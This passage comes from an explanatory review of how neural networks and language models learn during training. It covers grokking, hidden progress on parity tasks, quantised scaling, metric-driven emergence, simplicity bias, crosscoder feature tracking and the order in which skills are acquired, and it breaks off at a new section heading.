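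Following individual heads might reveal some of those smaller changes, but refined LLCs take a lot of computation, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated them only on toy models. Heads can also change roles, so a head's type at the end of training does not always indicate what it did earlier. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which different components took over the same algorithm during training, and in which induction heads later became heads that represent the task shown in the prompt.

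## Progress that the loss curve hides

Many small changes in a network can add up to a smooth loss curve. The loss can also stay flat for thousands of steps while the network builds a mechanism that doesn't yet improve its answers.

### Grokking on modular addition

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, with strong weight decay and 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent. Test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs and then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

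The finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It multiplies these to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.
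4. It adds up these scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the correct one scores 5. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output increased the loss greatly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent.

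Nanda and colleagues used this mechanism to define two progress measures, which they could calculate at every checkpoint. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five are missing, so it shows how well the network does by memorisation alone. Together, the measures divide training into three phases:

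| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | near zero | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | near zero | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The excluded loss rises in the middle phase because the network starts to rely on the key frequencies even for pairs it has memorised. The circuit is therefore in place well before test accuracy improves. Test loss drops only when weight decay removes the memorised solution, which needs larger weights than the circuit does.

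In the two-parameter network, weight decay can move the weights while the loss stays flat. It would push a run at (10, 0.1) along the zero-loss valley towards (1, 1), where the weights are smaller overall, and the function the network computes would hardly change. In modular addition, though, networks that fit the training pairs can give different answers on unseen pairs, so moving through the low-loss region can change test accuracy.

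Experiments support this role for weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks took longer to grok when weight decay was weaker, and didn't grok at all without some form of regularisation. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together. Barez and colleagues also cite Varma and others (2023), who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained further on a smaller dataset.

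Researchers need to know the final frequencies to calculate the progress measures, so Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network by hand first. They have no way to predict when the test loss will drop.

### Does grokking move a network to a more degenerate solution?

To test their view that grokking is a move to a basin with a lower local learning coefficient (LLC), Cullen and colleagues trained networks with squaring units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The LLC, which they estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy improved. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues followed a similar path until the network had generalised, then began to rise while the LLC kept falling. The loss landscape around the network's weights was therefore becoming both more sharply curved and more degenerate.

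Their formulas don't establish that the generalising solution has the lower LLC, so the evidence for a fall in the LLC comes from the measured curves. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give a memorising LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100, while the general formula for the late solution gives about 80,900. The late value would be lower only if many units duplicated one another, but Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC kept growing with width, which they take as evidence against simple redundancy. The comparison is also uneven because the memorising formula holds the first-layer weights fixed and the late formula doesn't.

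Fan and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since the basin in their modular arithmetic experiment shrank as the network generalised. But they measured its volume at a fixed loss, whereas the LLC measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the loss tolerance ε falls. For example, if the memorising basin has volume ε¹⁰ and the generalising one has volume 10⁻⁸ε⁵, the memorising basin is a thousand times larger at ε = 0.1, but the generalising basin is ten million times larger at ε = 0.001. Both findings could therefore be right, though nobody has measured the two quantities on the same network.

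If free energy governs the transition, it might also help predict the delay. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada hypothesised that the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in free energy between the memorising and generalising checkpoints. The fitted line sloped in the expected direction but explained little of the variation. A similar test on the toy model that compresses its inputs was inconclusive because the direction of the slope depended on how transitions were detected.

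The weak fit isn't surprising. The hypothesis borrows from the theory of chemical reactions, where the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada measured only the difference between the states. A footnote also reports that in a separate regression task, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a small model that generalised, so a low LLC doesn't identify the generalising solution when the architectures differ.

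### Hidden progress on parity

A network could also sit on a plateau because it is searching at random and hasn't yet found the solution. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* using sparse parity, a task where each of the n inputs is +1 or −1 and the correct answer is the product of k of them, such as x₁x₂x₃. The network has to learn which k inputs are in the product. This is hard because the product over any wrong set has zero correlation with the answer, even if only one input in the set is wrong.

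Researchers trained fifteen network designs to compute the product of two, three or four inputs out of as many as 30. Every design solved every problem in at least a fifth of runs at some learning rate. With nearly all designs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped quickly.

Several observations are evidence against random search. When the target is a product of three of the 50 inputs, there are 19,600 possible sets. If each step tested one at random, about 5 per cent of runs would succeed within the first 1,000 steps. In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw none succeed that early. Runs with the same initial weights but different minibatches took similar amounts of time, so the initial weights mattered more than the random choice of minibatches. Making the network wider also stopped helping beyond a certain size, whereas a random search should keep getting faster as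 more units search in parallel.

The gradient contains a small but consistent signal about which inputs matter. Take one ReLU unit with five inputs, each ±1, and all weights equal to 1. Suppose the correct answer is x₁x₂ and the loss is minus the product of the output and the correct answer. Averaged over all inputs, the first step of gradient descent raises the weights on x₁ and x₂ by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. The unit can't compute x₁x₂ by itself, but this step already separates the relevant inputs from the rest.

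With more inputs or a longer product, the difference becomes much smaller, so the network needs many examples to accumulate it. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since initialisation and found that it grew steadily during the plateau. They also proved that when an idealised network is trained by gradient flow on products of at least three inputs, its error stays at or above 49 per cent for nearly all of training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their proof for ordinary ReLU networks requires very large minibatches and a special initialisation, although their experiments also worked with a minibatch of one.

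### How small drops add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a smooth loss curve can consist entirely of sudden gains. Their quantisation hypothesis has three parts:

- What a model has to learn divides into separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and the model either has each one or doesn't.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful first.
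- The frequency with which the k-th quantum is useful follows a power law, proportional to 1/k^(α+1) for some positive α.

For example, let α be 1 and suppose that learning quantum k lowers the average loss by 1/k². If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, the model might learn the first at step 100, the second at step 400, and the k-th at step 100k². The loss then falls as follows, measured above its final value:

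| Step | Quanta learned | Size of latest drop | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1.645 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.395 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.221 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.118 |
| 25,600 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.061 |
| 102,400 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

Every gain in this example is an instantaneous drop in the loss. The first drop removes 61 per cent of the loss, but the 32nd removes only about 3 per cent of what is left. Later in training, the plotted curve looks like a smooth power law, with the remaining loss roughly halving whenever the number of steps quadruples.

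Michaud and colleagues reproduced the effect with 500 parity problems, each with its own label in the input and some much more common than others. The loss on each problem plateaued and then dropped, while the average loss followed a power law. The network learned the problems roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters in this study, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The hypothesis can explain this if predicting a token usually depends on many quanta, but that explanation makes the hypothesis hard to test. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their "riskiest", and acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.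 They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

Other models of learning give different timings. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law over subtasks from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel. The linear network with two modes also behaved this way, with its weaker mode growing long before it affected the loss. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantisation model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. In its alternative "Domino" model, an adaptive optimiser learns the n-th skill in a time proportional to n. In the example above, the network would then learn quantum 32 at step 3,200 instead of 102,400.

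### Splitting the loss with POLCA

If most tokens depend on several skills, the loss on a single token may still be too coarse to reveal any of them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address this with a method called POLCA, which divides the loss by direction in parameter space as well as by token:

1. **Choose the directions.** At regular checkpoints, find the direction of greatest curvature that is perpendicular to all those already chosen, and add it to the list. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole of training, since it probably reflects oscillation.
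2. **Split each token's loss.** For each direction and each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, multiply the slope of the token's loss in that direction by the distance the parameters moved along it, and add a small correction for curvature. The running total is the token's projected loss.
3. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction separately, drop the tokens whose projected loss rose overall, then group tokens whose curves have similar shapes and timing.

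Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and the parameters move 0.1 along each. Ignoring curvature, the first movement changes the loss by −0.2 and the second by +0.05. The token's ordinary loss curve shows only the total, −0.15.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a small transformer that adds two three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but not the carries, with digits that required a carry making up at most 51 per cent of any cluster. With POLCA, they made up 97 per cent of one cluster. The sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, in 36 per cent of the POLCA clusters and none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves.

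Part of the improvement comes from having more clusters to choose from, because POLCA makes a separate set for each direction and the comparison uses the best one. Even random directions produced a cluster with 90 per cent carries, though it included a smaller share of all the carries. But only 3 per cent of the clusters from random directions had a late change, so the high-curvature directions do seem to matter for finding clusters that change late.

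On a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found clusters with recognisable grammatical roles, such as commas after parenthetical phrases. Along one direction, the projected loss for nouns that rename a preceding noun changed in the opposite way to that for similar phrases in other roles, such as items in a list. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only padding tokens and continuations of multi-token nouns, with no sudden changes except very early in training.

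A sudden fall in projected loss doesn't necessarily mean a sudden gain in ability, because movement along another direction can cancel the fall. To show that a cluster reflects a skill, researchers would also need to test the model's behaviour or intervene on the direction. The method requires frequent checkpoints and repeated curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

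### Jumps created by the metric

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a model. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these abilities appear suddenly only under metrics that don't count partial improvement.

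Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent. A plot of exact matches looks flat and then rises sharply, although the model improved steadily. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) offers this kind of explanation for a benchmark on which scores across 19 models stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The last step in one set of problems was simple division, so the apparent jump may have come from errors accumulating over earlier steps.

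Replacing accuracy with a continuous score tests whether a sudden improvement is only an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance still began to improve at a particular pre-training loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. It can't fully explain grokking either, because the test loss is continuous and also drops suddenly.

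A continuous score can mislead too. One common score counts how many tokens would have to change to make an answer correct. When the answer is 1433 and each digit is a token, it gives 1434 and 9433 the same credit. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task this score barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones. A smooth curve under such a score doesn't show that the model was getting steadily closer to solving the task.

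Another approach is to look for several measurements that jump together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports this for continuous measurements including word length and vocabulary. Jumps that coincide are less likely to be an artefact of any one metric, but word length and vocabulary aren't independent evidence because both depend on the words a model produces.

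Repeating the training with different random seeds gives a stronger test. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored addition models by their loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously as the model improves. The runs still split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, which a threshold in the metric can't explain. Averaging over seeds can hide this split. If 30 per cent of runs succeed at one model size, 50 per cent at the next and 70 per cent at the one after, the average rises smoothly even though each run either learns the skill or doesn't.

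## The order in which image and language models learn

Researchers can find out which patterns a network has learned so far by testing each checkpoint on data that contains some patterns and lacks others, since a smooth loss curve doesn't show this. Such tests show that ordinary image classifiers and language models learn patterns in a fairly consistent order, starting with simple statistics of the data.

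### Means and covariances before finer detail

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on altered ones to investigate the distributional simplicity bias. This is the hypothesis that a network uses low-order statistics of its inputs first and higher-order ones only later. First-order statistics are means, such as the average brightness of each pixel in pictures of ships. Second-order statistics are covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

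A Taylor expansion gives some reason to expect this order. For an input with a single coordinate x and mean μ, the average loss is

E[ℓ(x)] = ℓ(μ) + (1/2)ℓ″(μ)E[(x − μ)²] + (1/6)ℓ‴(μ)E[(x − μ)³] + …

The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on shrink quickly, so at the start of training the low-order terms should matter most. Belrose and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than proof. The derivatives are taken with respect to the input, so they don't describe the curvature of the loss landscape, whose axes are the parameters.

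The experiments used two kinds of altered image. For the first, Belrose and colleagues edited pictures of one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of another class. Suppose a pixel's brightness has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in class A, and a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 20 in class B. A value of 110 in a class A picture becomes 170. The full method uses a matrix to match all the means and covariances together, while changing each picture as little as possible. If a network relies on these statistics, it should assign the edited picture to class B.

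For the second kind, they generated images that match a class's means, or its means and covariances, but are otherwise as random as possible. For CIFAR-10, these images look nothing like the ships or frogs they represent.

Early in training, the networks responded to both kinds of synthetic image as the hypothesis predicts. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, one type of convolutional network assigned more than 40 per cent of the edited CIFAR-10 pictures to the new class, where guessing would give 10 per cent. On the random images, accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level when only the means matched than when the covariances matched too. Some networks early in training did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones. Accuracy on the synthetic images later fell, often below chance. Network size made little difference to these accuracy curves.

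For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of n-grams, or sequences of n tokens. This follows from representing each position in a text as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry is 1 for the token at that position and 0 for all the others. The average of an entry is how often its token occurs at that position. The average product of two entries, one from each of two neighbouring positions, is how often the two tokens occur together.

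One study measured the loss of Pythia language model checkpoints on random text generated from the single-token (unigram) and token-pair (bigram) frequencies of the models' training data. The loss reached its low point on unigram text first and then on bigram text, both between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, probably because the models had begun to rely on patterns that the random text lacks. In the larger models the loss later fell again, apparently because they could work out the statistics of the random text from its earlier tokens.

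Runs from different random seeds gave almost the same curves. Belrose and colleagues also trained two small models with a longer learning rate warmup of 14,300 steps, which didn't consistently change the shape of the curves. The usual warmup therefore doesn't seem to cause the early order.

### Interactions among more and more words

Counting n-grams becomes impractical as n grows, because there are too many possible sequences. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead limited how many tokens can interact, wherever they are in the text. In a two-way interaction, one word changes the probability of another regardless of the rest of the text. In a three-way interaction, the effect also depends on a third word. For example, "hot" may make "dog" more likely in a text that mentions mustard but not in one that mentions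 the weather.

Rende and colleagues trained transformers to produce text in which only a limited number of tokens interact. The attention weights in these models don't depend on the input, and the activations are squared between layers. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together, as in the 2x₁x₂ term of (x₁ + x₂)², so each added layer allows more tokens to interact. A model with n layers allows interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, which is 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six. The researchers then sampled text from these models to make "clones" of the original dataset. One two-layer sample includes the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

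Rende and colleagues next trained an ordinary transformer with four attention blocks to fill in missing words in simple children's stories, and tested it on the clones. Its loss hardly changed after 10,000 steps on the three-way clone, levelled off around 30,000 on the nine-way clone, and was still falling at 100,000 on the 33-way clone. The order was similar on Wikipedia text, and in a small model that predicts the next token, although that model's loss fell in a single smooth curve. They warn that their sampling method may have left unintended correlations in the clones.

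A synthetic experiment connects this order to saddle-to-saddle dynamics. When Rende and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their special transformer on data with four-way interactions, the loss plateaued at the level of the best two-way approximation and again at the level of the best three-way one. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's.

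The gradients explain why the last layer learns first. If the first layer's weights are zero, so is their gradient, because the slope of a square is zero at zero. The last layer can still learn two-way interactions directly from the input through a skip connection. For a simplified two-layer model, Rende and colleagues showed that three-way correlations in the data can make the resulting stopping point unstable, so training moves away from it as it would from a saddle. They didn't calculate how long this takes, and their analysis doesn't cover ordinary attention.

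### Spectral bias and features that are never learned

In 2019, Rahaman and others reported that networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Curvature can explain this in the kernel regime, where training hardly changes the internal features. With squared error, the loss in this regime is close to a quadratic bowl, and at small learning rates the error shrinks faster along directions of higher curvature. At a learning rate of 0.5, the error halves in one step where the curvature is 1, but takes about 138 steps where it is 0.01. In common networks, the slowly varying parts tend to lie along the high-curvature directions, so the landscape can produce an order of learning without any saddle points.

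A network that learns a simple feature first may never learn a harder one. Shah and others showed this in 2020 with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between classes made no difference to their predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

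A likely reason is that once the network can classify every image by its digit, the loss is almost zero, so little is left to drive it to learn about the photograph. A language model's loss never gets close to zero. Learning a new pattern can still lower it, so language models are more likely to keep learning harder features.

### Following features with crosscoders

The tests so far detect only patterns that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder lets them search a network's activations more broadly. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers interpret by reading the texts that activate it most. But separate dictionaries for two checkpoints don't show which direction in one corresponds to which in the other.

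A crosscoder solves this by using a single list of features for all the checkpoints. Let a₁, a₂, … be the activation vectors that successive checkpoints produce for the same token. The crosscoder calculates

f = σ(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

and reconstructs the activations of checkpoint t as D_t f + c_t. The entries of f show which features are active, E_t and D_t are matrices for each checkpoint, b and c_t are vectors, and σ sets weak activations to zero. Column i of D_t gives the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features, and the penalty is larger when the feature's column is longer. If a feature is absent at a checkpoint, the cheapest solution is to make its column there almost zero. The length of the column therefore measures how strongly the feature is present.

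Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using activations from one middle layer of each model. They measured a feature's strength at each checkpoint by the length of its column in the crosscoder's decoder matrix for that checkpoint. To check this measure, they trained separate linear probes to detect some of the features at each checkpoint. The probes made larger errors when the columns were shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and column length.

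Most of the sampled features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the randomly initialised network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various times afterwards. Many features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost perpendicular to their earlier direction. They then rotated more slowly, and most of the new features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

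Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. This puts the findings from two of the studies on one timeline:

| Pythia step | Tokens seen | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64–256 | 0.1–0.5 billion | lowest early loss on random unigram and bigram text | Belrose and colleagues |
| about 1,000 | 2 billion | most new features start to form | Ge and colleagues |
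| 1,000–5,000 | 2–10 billion | features for the previous token appear | Ge and colleagues |
| after 8,000 | 17 billion | the 12-billion-parameter model infers bigram statistics from context | Belrose and colleagues |
| mostly 10,000–100,000 | 21–210 billion | induction and context-sensitive features appear | Ge and colleagues |

Previous-token features come before induction features, as in the small transformers described earlier. But the induction features appear surprisingly late. In the models that Olsson and others studied, induction heads had formed by about 5 billion tokens. The models differ, and a head can start working before a crosscoder finds a clear feature for it in a particular layer.

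Ge and colleagues also used a language model to rate the complexity of 100 features, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that unites varied contexts. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in timing.

To find out whether the features affect the model's behaviour, they estimated how much each one contributes to specific tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features for the end of a phrase like "near the desk", and the most important features changed between checkpoints. Removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it, which shows that the model uses them.

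### From statistics to sparse features

If few new features form before step 1,000, the rapid fall in the loss by then must have another cause. Ge and colleagues found that the models' predictions quickly came to match the unigram and bigram frequencies of the data, and that the loss approached the lowest value possible from those frequencies alone. They therefore divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. This fits Belrose and colleagues' results, in which Pythia's loss on random unigram and bigram text stopped rising at around the same step.

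The names of the phases are slightly misleading, because a bigram is also a pattern in the data that the network has learned. The phases differ in how the network represents these patterns. A crosscoder detects features that are active on only a few tokens, so it could miss knowledge spread across many dimensions. Ge and colleagues also found that most features in the first two layers of the smaller model existed from initialisation, so the turning point they describe applies mainly to the middle layers.

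Features can keep changing after a skill seems complete. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare two or three checkpoints at a time. One feature shared by early Pythia checkpoints, at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, detected the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". Later features responded to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift from specific tokens to abstract groups continued after accuracy had levelled off.

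### How activations spread out and contract

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model's activations occupy. This is the geometry of the activations, not of the loss landscape. They passed 15,000 text sequences through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of each sequence. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

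exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions hold equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one holds 97 per cent and the others hold 1 per cent each, it is about 1.2.

In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the effective rank went through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily:

1. **Warmup.** The activations rapidly collapse onto a few dominant directions while the learning rate is rising.
2. **Expansion.** The activations spread into many more directions, and the effective rank grows two- to threefold. Li and colleagues call this the "entropy-seeking" phase.
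3. **Contraction.** The variance concentrates along the main directions again, in what they call the "compression-seeking" phase.

OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training, so three phases may not be the full sequence.

Li and colleagues linked the phases to behaviour with a measure of memorisation. For each token, an n-gram model found the longest preceding phrase that occurred in the training data and made a prediction from what came after it there. They calculated how closely the language model's probabilities followed the n-gram model's. In Pythia, the agreement peaked towards the end of the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. On TriviaQA, where the model has to supply a fact, most of the improvement came during the contraction.

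They suggest that TriviaQA depends more on long-range context, which the model learns in the later phase. The evidence is only that effective rank and accuracy changed at the same time, and nobody changed the effective rank to see whether accuracy changed with it.

A small model with linear features, a linear classifier and cross-entropy loss goes through all three phases only if some classes are much more common than others and the features have fewer dimensions than there are classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation vectors have dimensions. The phases could therefore come from the combination of the loss function, the token frequencies and the limited number of dimensions, without anything specific to transformers.

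### The Implicit Curriculum study

Liu and colleagues compared the order in which different models acquire whole skills, using 91 short tasks. Fifty-three of the tasks are simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple operations, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families, each trained on a different mixture of data. By the study's main definition, a model acquired a skill when its accuracy on the task first passed 80 per cent.

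Liu and colleagues found that language models learned copying and easy questions about pronouns first, followed by changes of case, then changes of word form such as plurals. Translation and other tasks that need knowledge came later, and multi-step problems mostly came last. They compared the models' learning orders using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Over 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

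The paper's methods section lists only nine models, which would give 36 pairs, but the table of correlations includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B, which makes 45 pairs. Leaving out Pythia-2.8B changes the average correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82.

The choice of threshold matters much more. With a relative threshold of half each model's best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was 0.09. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold is the better test because it marks when the underlying computation starts to work. But fixed thresholds may also make the models look more alike. A skill that a model never acquires goes in a group at the end of its order, so tasks too hard for every model add to the agreement.

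The spacing of the checkpoints limits how finely the study can order skills. Liu and colleagues report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Even at the closer spacing, the second checkpoint comes after features start to form in Pythia and after previous-token features appear. The study therefore covers a later part of training than most of the changes in the timeline above.

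### Do prerequisites come first?

Liu and colleagues predicted that a model would learn the parts of a composite task no later than the task itself. This was true in 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent). In 19 cases, the model learned the composite task before one of its parts, and in three it learned the task before both. The paper describes the 76 cases as composite tasks, but its suite contains only 38 such tasks.

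All three of those exceptions involved giving the first letter. The simple version of that task uses a phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use a single word. The simple task, which was supposed to be a prerequisite, may therefore have been harder than the operation the composites needed.

The 54 successes don't show that the model builds composite skills out of simple ones. A model that gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 72 per cent of the time. It therefore passes the 80 per cent threshold on each step but not on the composite, even if the two skills developed separately. Ties also count as successes, as do composites that the model never learns, including most tasks that require reversing a word.

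In a second test, Liu and colleagues examined whether a model's internal activations could predict how a skill develops. For each task, they averaged activations over prompts that the model answered correctly. This average, called a function vector, represents what the model is doing when it performs the task. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at every checkpoint from the accuracy on the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

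For 26 composite tasks, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape, even if the predicted accuracy is too high or too low. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, R² for OLMo-2 13B rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error in accuracy grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. Composite skills therefore seem to share something that the simple ones don't capture. The method can't forecast a skill the model doesn't have yet, because it needs correct answers to calculate the function vector.

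### Frequency, simplicity or dependence

Models may learn in this order because they learn common patterns first, as the quantisation hypothesis proposes. The n-gram results fit this explanation, but they fit a preference for simple patterns equally well. Every occurrence of "the dog barked" contains "the dog", so the shorter phrase is always at least as common. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare patterns of equal length but different frequency, or of equal frequency but different length. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment with parity problems of equal difficulty, models learned the more common problems first.

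The role of frequency is harder to assess for larger skills. The model Amber learned mostly from natural language and the model Crystal from a mixture with a large share of code, yet Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the orders in which the two models learned skills. The exact proportions of the data therefore may not matter much. But all large collections of text have a great deal in common, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare the order with how often the training data requires each skill.

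The problem with simplicity is that each study defines it differently, for example as the order of a statistic, the number of interacting tokens or a rating by a language model. A feature can also be simple in its final form but hard to find. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) analyses networks that must learn the product of k inputs out of D. Once a network has identified the right inputs, the number of units it needs is proportional to k and does not depend on D. To find those inputs, it needs many more samples or a more varied set of hidden units. In the paper's idealised model, the number of samples multiplied by the effective number of distinct units must grow roughly as D^(k−1). For a product of three inputs, doubling D therefore quadruples this requirement, although the finished solution is no more complex.

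Dependence between skills has the best causal evidence, but only for a few features. When Olsson and others changed the architecture so that induction heads no longer needed a previous-token head, in-context learning appeared earlier. None of the pretraining studies described here includes a comparable intervention. On present evidence, frequent, low-order statistics account for early language-model training, and dependence helps explain when induction appears. The order of most later skills doesn't yet have a well-tested explanation.

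### What a shared order implies about the landscape

These measurements show what a checkpoint computes or represents, but not where the model is in its loss landscape. Networks with identical outputs can be at points with very different sharpness. A plateau in the loss on a clone, or a peak in effective rank, doesn't show that the model is near a saddle point.

If models with different seeds, sizes and training data learn in a similar order, the geometric cause must be something that all their landscapes share, rather than a peculiarity of one starting point or one region of the landscape. In linear networks, for example, the negative curvatures at saddle points come from the statistics of the data.

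The features in Pythia are harder to fit into a simple saddle-to-saddle account. If training gained one feature at each saddle, features should start to affect the network one after another, but Ge and colleagues found that most began to form at around step 1,000. They also found that some features formed abruptly and others gradually. Many separate transitions could still have happened close together, since the only public checkpoints around that point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Measuring the Hessian at more frequent checkpoints between those steps would show whether negative curvature along particular directions comes before the features that form there.

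## How the optimiser and the data change the order

Researchers have to intervene in training to test whether the geometry of the loss landscape causes the order of learning or is only correlated with it. Changing only the optimiser leaves the landscape the same but changes the path that training takes across it. If the network then learns features in a different order, the landscape alone can't have determined the order.

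### Splitting a run at the edge of stability

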